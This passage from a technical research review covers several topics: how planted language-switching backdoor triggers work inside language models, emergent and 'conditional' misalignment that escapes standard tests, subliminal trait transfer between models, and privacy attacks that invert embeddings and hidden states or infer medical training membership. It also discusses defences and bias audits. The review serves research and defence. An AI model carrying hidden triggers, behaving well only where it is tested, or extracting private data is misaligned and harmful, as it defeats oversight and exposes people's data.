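Their main method was activation patching. They gave the model an English opening followed by a fake trigger, and replaced the output of a single attention head with that head's average output after the real trigger. They then measured how much this raised the probability of $y$, the first token of the French continuation:

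$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, one head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

If the replacement raises the probability from 1% to 5%, $\Delta$ is ln 5, or about 1.6. The ten heads with the largest values were the "trigger heads".

Lasnier and colleagues found the "language heads" in a similar way, but without a trigger. They gave the model an English opening, replaced one head's output with its average output on French openings, and again measured the probability of a French continuation. To compare the two lists of ten heads, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number of different heads overall. If the lists share $s$ heads, the index is

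$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}$$

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French ($J$ = 0.33) and six for German ($J$ = 0.43). Across all three model sizes, the lists shared three to six heads. Lists chosen at random would have an average $J$ below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, depended on many of the same language heads, so the planted triggers probably did not create those heads.

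The shared heads also produced similar outputs in both situations. For each model, the researchers took the head that stood out most on both lists and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less similar.

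The network detects the trigger well before the upper layers, where most of the trigger heads are. When the researchers patched whole layers instead of single heads, they found that information about the trigger had collected at its last token by 7.5% to 25% of the way through the network.

Lasnier and colleagues then switched off the shared heads to test whether the models needed them. For German, this reduced the probability of the right continuation more than switching off random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. The evidence that the French backdoor depends on the shared heads is therefore weak, although patching shows that they can contribute to it.

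Some overlap between trigger heads and language heads was to be expected, because a trigger that makes a model write French has to engage whatever makes French words likely, at least near the output. The finding is still useful because it means a backdoor need not produce abnormal activity there. But a trigger for harmful behaviour might work differently, and at least four of each ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads.

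A follow-up on the 8-billion-parameter model, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), examined what happens between recognition and output. About ten heads across four early layers combine the trigger's tokens, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the total effect. Linear probes for language then continue to classify the hidden state as English until late in the network, although the model is about to write French. The signal therefore crosses the middle layers along directions the model doesn't normally use for language, and joins its ordinary language processing near the end. A defender who looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it. In *LLM Forensics*, sparse autoencoder features from this stretch of the residual stream gave the most control over the backdoor, while features from attention and MLP outputs could reveal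 a trigger but weren't useful for changing the behaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

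The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. An answer counted as misaligned if a second model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

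In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in models without safety training and in the reasoning model o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

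#### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its middle layer. They recorded each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly.

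The most powerful feature was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added its direction to the hidden states of the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. Subtracting it from the hidden states of the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in this feature also distinguished every misaligned model in the experiments from every aligned one.

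Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens the villain features because they make bad car advice more likely. But a villain also behaves badly in other ways, so the model becomes misaligned on other subjects too.

Several of the nine features other than the toxic persona represent sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature produced factual errors.

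Later work on open models supports the general account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web pages from a pretraining dataset for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

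Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the hidden states gave a small set of directions that was largely the same across four subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

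This is good evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but the removal result is harder to interpret. The edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have reduced misalignment by blocking that learning rather than by stopping the behaviour from generalising. In Nadaf's own runs with insecure code, the security-course control also failed, with misalignment of 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version and 1.8% to 5.2% after ordinary insecure code.

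#### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to prevent or reverse. In the OpenAI experiments, it appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code in the training data was bad. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably at 5% bad data, before the tests found any misalignment. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on secure code for 35 small steps reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

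Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that adding harmless training data can hide misalignment from standard tests. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also passed the standard tests, but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code.

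The cue can be a subject instead of a format. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. These models in effect have a backdoor that nobody deliberately planted. The harmless examples taught them to behave well in ordinary contexts, but prompts that resembled the harmful examples still brought out misaligned behaviour.

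Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question the repairs on other grounds in *An Emergent Mirage*. In their first runs, 40 examples of good financial advice realigned Qwen2.5-14B, and further training on bad advice did not misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

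Low rates of misalignment also need to be compared with the rates that follow harmless training. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports that fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with malicious code. Nearly any unusual fine-tuning might therefore produce a few misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could behave quite differently, so a single rate can also hide what has changed.

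### Traits carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training examples that look harmless, unlike the visibly bad examples in emergent misalignment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student often became more likely to name the teacher's animal as its favourite. Misalignment could spread the same way, and code or written reasoning could also carry a trait.

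Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical account of why it helps if teacher and student start from the same weights. Call the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's $\Delta$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how the outputs respond to each weight. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference in outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. Projecting this change onto $\Delta$ gives

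$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

A simple model could have two weights that both add to the numbers it writes, with the second also controlling how much it favours owls. Raising the teacher's second weight by 1 makes its numbers 1 higher. Gradient descent on those numbers raises both of the student's weights equally, and the student matches the teacher's numbers once each weight has risen by 0.5. The student thus gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls from numbers alone. If the second weight instead lowered the numbers, the same training data would reduce that weight by 0.5, and the student would favour owls less than before.

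Strictly, this argument applies only to a teacher whose weights have changed, and an instruction doesn't change weights. But other researchers have argued that the instruction acts much like a fixed direction added to the teacher's hidden states, and that the student learns to imitate that direction.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B and found stronger effects for politicians. A control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump did so in about 78%. But elephants, dogs and tigers became *less* popular after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B, and chess moves carried preferences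 less well than numbers did. For the panda teacher, a simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.53.

#### A quirk of one training method?

Most experiments with open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that trait transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

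The effect also depended on the text around the question. A student trained and tested with its standard opening instruction, which says "You are Qwen", named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When Nief and colleagues removed the instruction for the test, the figure was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. In students that had learned to favour cats or eagles, applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect. Applying them everywhere except that word produced very little, so the model's own name was working much like a trigger.

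*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) overturned the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) had already shown transfer with full fine-tuning, using a teacher whose preference came from a direction added to its hidden states.

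Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones, except at low ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise the lists when there are few examples, but that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the data when there are many, or when there are tight limits on how much its weights can change. Their results don't resolve the point about context, because they used the model's standard instruction in both training and testing.

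#### Must the teacher and student match?

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers failed between different base models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose training histories are public. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much those students' preference had increased:

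| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

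The effect is usually tiny when models don't share starting weights, but there are exceptions. The largest increase between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the transfer depends on which numbers the teacher prefers. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers within each list largely eliminated the effect, even though shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears. The student models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Tang and colleagues used models fresh from pretraining, so the signal may take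 a different form in each.

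## What hidden states reveal about private data

A hidden state looks meaningless to a person, but it can reveal private information because it may contain most of the text from which the network computed it. Similarly, a list of numbers can pass on a preference for owls without mentioning owls.

In an inversion attack, someone who obtains a hidden state uses it to reconstruct the input, which threatens anyone whose data pass through the model. Membership inference threatens the people whose data trained the model, because the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was included. The attacker usually does this from the model's outputs, without needing to see a hidden state.

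### Guessing and correcting

Many search systems store an embedding of each document, a single vector that a language model computes from the whole text. They embed each query the same way and look for the nearest stored vectors. A company may keep its documents private and send only the embeddings to an outside database service, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

Early attacks recovered some of a text's words but not their order. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a much stronger attack called vec2text. The attacker has an embedding $e$ and can submit texts to the model $\phi$ that produced it. The aim is to find the text whose own embedding is most similar to $e$:

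$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text makes a guess and improves it:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess from $e$.
2. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with $e$.
3. A second language model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
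4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings match or stop getting closer.

In one example, the hidden text gave the glass artist Nabo Gass's date and place of birth as 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and place, 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and a similarity of 0.99. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

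Vec2text recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds when it re-embedded its guesses, compared with 4.2% for a version that corrected its guesses without re-embedding them. Keeping several candidates in each round raised exact recovery to 92% for 32-token Wikipedia passages. The attack was also tested on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of the patients' real ones. It recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of full names, so an imperfect reconstruction can still identify a patient.

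Longer texts were much harder. For passages averaging 81 tokens, embedded with an OpenAI model, vec2text recovered 8% exactly.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main tests with the original attack models and got almost the same results, 94% at 32 tokens and 8.1% at 81 tokens. They found that an attack model works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The model trained for up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages. On several other datasets, their reconstructions were clearly worse than those in the original study, possibly because that study had used versions of the attack model with more training.

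The most surprising result was that an attack could recover some passwords from their embeddings, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. One attack model recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, while another recovered none. However, each password was the entire text, and one in the middle of a long document would probably be harder to recover.

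### Commercial embeddings

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on two commercial embedding models and on GTR-base, the open model used for the 92% result. They tested it on 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and white space.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
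|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not patients' notes. Many may have followed a familiar pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test the attack models without the right embedding, so it is unclear how much of their success came from guessing likely phrases.

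But a determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time, whereas the 92% result came from 50 rounds with several candidates kept at a time. The smaller search probably explains part of the drop for GTR-base, although the texts and training data also differed. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that OpenAI's embeddings are less private than Mistral's under every attack.

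In all the reconstruction attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares, the attacker needs not only a stolen vector but also either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Access is often easy to get, since anyone can pay to use a commercial embedding model. Training one attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, but a newer method, Zero2Text, needs no training.

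### Reading a prompt from GPT-2's last layer

A document embedding is a single vector, so a longer text has to fit into the same space as a short one. A language model's hidden states contain a vector for every token, which gives an attacker much more information about the text.

In models like GPT-2, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore try tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first hidden state, then move on to the second position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a ten-token prompt this way takes at most 500,000 trials, compared with about $10^{47}$ for trying every possible ten-token prompt.

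This gives a unique answer only if different prompts always produce different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that they do for transformer language models that meet certain conditions, as GPT-2 does.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used gradients to reduce the number of tokens they had to test. At each position, they adjusted an artificial token vector until the smallest GPT-2 model produced nearly the target hidden state in its last layer. They then tested the real tokens closest to that vector and kept the first that reproduced the target state. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps.

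The most frequent errors involved "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 should have been tokens that start a new word. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors for common words lie close together, so a small error in the search returns a neighbouring word. Names, technical terms and digits are further apart and easier to recover. If so, the attack tends to miss the words that matter least for privacy. But the counts alone are weak evidence for this, because "the" would be the most frequent error even if the attack were equally likely to miss every word.

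The missing words were still present in the hidden states. On 100 prompts of the same kind, the method of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token and was 47 times as fast as the more accurate version of the new method. But with the slower method, the remaining error jumps sharply at the first wrong token, so an attacker without the original text can tell whether the reconstruction has failed.

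These attacks matter most when a phone runs part of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which would normally have the model's weights. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only ten-token prompts on the last layer of one small model, whereas a phone would often send states from an earlier layer. The proof also covers longer prompts, but an error at one position makes every later position harder to recover.

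### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker needs some prior knowledge of the person and then confirms that they were in the training data. That alone can be damaging, because if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, confirming that someone was in the training data reveals that they had cancer. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) also describes this risk.

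The attack is possible because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. Moritz Knolle and colleagues reported in *Nature* in June 2026 that the number of highly exposed patients rises substantially with a medical model's capacity. According to the abstract listed by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, underrepresented groups are more exposed, and averages can hide the risk to individuals.

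*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses chest X-rays to test whether a model exposes patients more when it strongly encodes their age, sex or race. If so, erasing demographic information could improve both fairness and privacy.

#### Two hundred classifiers

Researchers took frozen vectors from three foundation models and trained small classifiers, called heads, on them to detect findings. For each setup, they trained 200 heads, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, chosen so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 heads.

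They scored how well each head fitted each X-ray. A head gives every finding a number, positive for "present" and negative for "absent". The score is the average of these numbers after reversing the sign for findings the patient doesn't have. If a head gives 2 to a finding that is present and −3 to one that is absent, the score is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

If an X-ray's scores average $\mu_{\text{in}}$ across the heads trained on it and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ across the others, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$, its exposure is

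$$\theta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For bell-shaped scores, this equals the AUC for telling the two sets of heads apart. With averages of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, for example, $\theta$ is $\Phi(1.41)$ = 0.92. A patient's exposure is the highest value among their X-rays.

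The next table gives the results for CheXpert. The larger head has one hidden layer of 512 units.

| Foundation model | Head | AUC for diagnosis | AUC of the attack | Patients with exposure of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | Larger | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2 | Linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | Larger | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
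| RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO | Larger | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The larger heads leaked far more about who was in the training data but did not diagnose any better. If an attacker accepts one false alarm for every 1,000 people outside the training data, the attack on RAD-DINO identifies 12.4% of the people in it when the model uses the larger head and 2.9% when it uses the linear one.

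The length of training mattered as much as the size of the head. After 5 passes through the data instead of 30, the larger RAD-DINO head had an attack AUC of 0.694, the same as the linear head's. In the extra training, it apparently learned details of individual patients that didn't help with new patients.

These figures are closer to a worst case than to an everyday attack. An outsider would need the patient's X-ray and diagnoses, and enough similar records to train comparison models. RAD-DINO's earlier training also included CheXpert images, so its results may overstate the leak from a model without that earlier exposure.

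#### Encoding does not predict exposure

Askari and Golnari then trained linear probes for sex, race and age, and measured how strongly each patient's own group was encoded. They compared this with the patient's exposure, controlling for the numbers of X-rays and findings, group size and how unusual the patient's vectors were.

Because the lack of a significant correlation would not show that there was none, the researchers required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the encoding to explain less than 1% of the variation in exposure. All 72 comparisons on CheXpert met both conditions, and no correlation was larger than 0.035. On the NIH X-rays, 22 of 28 correlations fell within the limits. The six exceptions all concerned age in the larger heads, and they were negative, so patients whose age was more strongly encoded were slightly less exposed.

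This makes sense because thousands of patients share the same sex and age group. An attack has to detect the effect of including one patient, which is larger for someone unlike the rest. Patients with more findings, rare findings or few similar neighbours were more exposed, although all the measured traits together left most of the variation in exposure unexplained.

The pattern looks different across whole foundation models, where RAD-DINO encoded demographics most strongly and leaked most, while BiomedCLIP was lowest on both. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence, or richer vectors could increase both demographic encoding and leakage.

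#### Erasing demographics

Askari and Golnari also used LEACE, a method of linear concept erasure, to remove sex, race and age from the CheXpert vectors. The attack AUC hardly changed, going from 0.907 to 0.913 for the larger RAD-DINO head and from 0.694 to 0.695 for the linear one. BiomedCLIP's results hardly changed either.

Erasure did affect fairness. With BiomedCLIP, the larger head called sick patients healthy more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group, and erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The AUC for diagnosis fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. However, BiomedCLIP's error rate for patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients also narrowed, but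 the change was too uncertain to count as a clear improvement.

The erasure was incomplete, which weakens the privacy result for the larger heads. A nonlinear probe could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's vectors with an AUC of 0.994, and a head with a hidden layer could use that information too. This objection applies less to the linear heads, but Askari and Golnari ran that test only once. The comparisons between individual patients are therefore stronger evidence that demographic encoding and exposure are separate problems.

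A model that memorises patients can cause harm even without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's records changes the model's predictions for that patient's later records, including some records made after the patient's health had changed. A model that relies partly on the patient's identity instead of signs of disease could miss a new illness.

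### What protection costs

Adding random noise to an embedding makes inversion harder, but too much noise also ruins the search system. Morris and colleagues measured both effects. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Search quality (0 to 1) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
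| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise of 0.01 lowers search quality by only 2%, but it protects the text much less than the earlier test suggested. The attack models in that test had been trained on clean embeddings. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to remove the noise and then reconstructed the text. At the same noise level, their attack reached a BLEU of 49, compared with 19 for vec2text trained on noisy embeddings and 63 for vec2text without any noise.

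Rounding the numbers in an embedding is a simpler defense. Seputis and colleagues stored each number with 8 bits, which lowered the BLEU scores of reconstructed text from 36–63 to 16–27 across five datasets. Search quality fell by at most 0.005. They acknowledge that an attacker could train on rounded embeddings and recover some of the lost detail.

A defender can also choose the direction of the noise. In *TextCrafter*, Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025) trained a network to add noise that hides personal information while preserving what a classifier needs. On four classification tasks, accuracy was about 75% to 79%, compared with 63% to 73% for ordinary noise that gave similar protection. Accuracy without protection was 86% to 98.5%, so the defence still reduced it considerably. They tested the defence only against vec2text, and an attack designed to defeat it might recover more personal information.

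Smaller heads and shorter training can protect against membership inference with little loss in diagnostic performance. For RAD-DINO on CheXpert, switching to a linear head cut the attack AUC from 0.907 to 0.694 without reducing diagnostic performance. On the NIH data, BiomedCLIP lost about 0.02 in diagnostic AUC with either a linear head or shorter training. Shrinking RAD-DINO's hidden layer to 8 units lowered the attack AUC on CheXpert to 0.552, but caused a larger diagnostic loss, with diagnostic AUC dropping to 0.665.

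Georg Kaissis, who worked on the *Nature* study, also recommends differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model, usually by adding noise during training. The Technical University of Munich's account of the study also lists strict control of access to models as a safeguard (TUM, 2026). Askari and Golnari tested neither safeguard, so their results don't show how much accuracy these classifiers would lose with differential privacy.

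## Testing a hidden layer for bias

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a language model treats patients differently because of their gender. An audit of its hidden layers has to establish that a layer encodes gender, and then that the model's answers depend on that encoding. The auditor first chooses a layer, collects texts or images that differ in gender, trains a probe and compares it with controls. Editing the activation vectors to see whether the answers change is worthwhile only after these steps.

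### Choosing a layer and building pairs

The choice of layer affects the result. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, scanned every layer of two small language models for gender, race, religion and age. When only some of the texts mentioned the attribute, the last layer was never the best one to probe. Using the best layer instead of the last raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.06, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute. This makes sense for attributes stated in the text, because early layers stay close to the input words. A judgement about a person, such as whether to hire them, may form in much later layers. An auditor who tries every layer should pick one using part of the data and report its score on the rest, since the best of a dozen noisy scores is usually too high.

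Hai and Li used pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker, such as "man" or "woman". They placed the markers in 340 contexts, each of which combined a sentence frame with a profession, trait or activity. Every context occurred with both markers, so a probe could not succeed by learning that engineers tend to be men. They put all the sentences from a given context in either the training set or the test set. An auditor can't swap the patient's sex in an X-ray, so the nearest equivalent is to match patients on diagnosis, age and anything else that shows on the image.

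More flexible probes are not necessarily better detectors, because they need more data before their extra capacity helps. With 300 texts, linear probes detected the attribute in 69 of 72 settings, compared with 53 for a small neural network and 46 for another nonlinear classifier.

### Could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

If the texts indicate gender through first names, a probe could memorise that "Emily" belongs to one group and "Greg" to the other, even if the model has never connected the names with gender. The probe would only need the hidden state to encode which name appeared in the text.

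*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

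They tried this on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), using hidden states from an older language model called ELMo:

| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest could learn a meaningless labelling almost as well. Reducing the number of hidden units reliably made a probe more selective, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not.

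As a control in the audit with first names, the auditor would divide the names at random into two invented groups. If the probe scores 95% for gender and 93% for the invented groups, the gender score mostly shows that the probe can recognise names. The auditor can also test the probe on names outside its training data, where memorised labels don't help.

Low selectivity doesn't show that the attribute is missing, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain random labels. Hidden states encode word identity, and any labelling of words can be worked out from that. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity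 (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

Barez and colleagues still present random labels as the baseline for judging a probe, but a control can also test for one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label but removed any other pattern. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. A medical audit could similarly shuffle the sex labels among patients with the same diagnosis. If a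 probe trained on the shuffled labels does as well as the real one, the layer may encode only the diagnosis.

### When a negative result means nothing

The probe's task is very easy on sentence pairs. Hai and Li tested six language models for the four attributes, and the probe's AUC on pairs was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With the same models, the AUC is lower on ordinary documents, most of which don't mention the attribute.

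To calculate how far it falls, Hai and Li assume that the marked texts form two clusters, one for each group, whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart. Texts without a marker lie halfway between. A share $a$ of the texts has a marker. The AUC compares a random text from one group with a random text from the other, so there are three cases. Both texts have a marker with probability $a^2$, and the distance between their clusters is $s$. Only one has a marker with probability $2a(1-a)$, and the distance is $s/2$. Neither has one with probability $(1-a)^2$, and the probe can only guess. Together these give what Hai and Li call the purity law for the best possible probe:

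$$\text{AUC} = a^2\,F\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2a(1-a)\,F\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

Here $F$ is the normal distribution function, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the separation grows. If 30% of the texts have a marker and the separation is perfect, the AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. Under these assumptions no classifier can do better, because 49% of the comparisons contain no information about the groups. With 300 texts, 30% of them marked, Hai and Li measured AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73. Someone who didn't know about this limit might take these values as evidence of mild bias, although the same models had scored 1.000 on pairs.

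#### How many marked texts an audit needs

A small sample can hide the attribute completely. If a probe knows nothing, its AUC on $n_+$ texts from one group and $n_-$ from the other varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}$$

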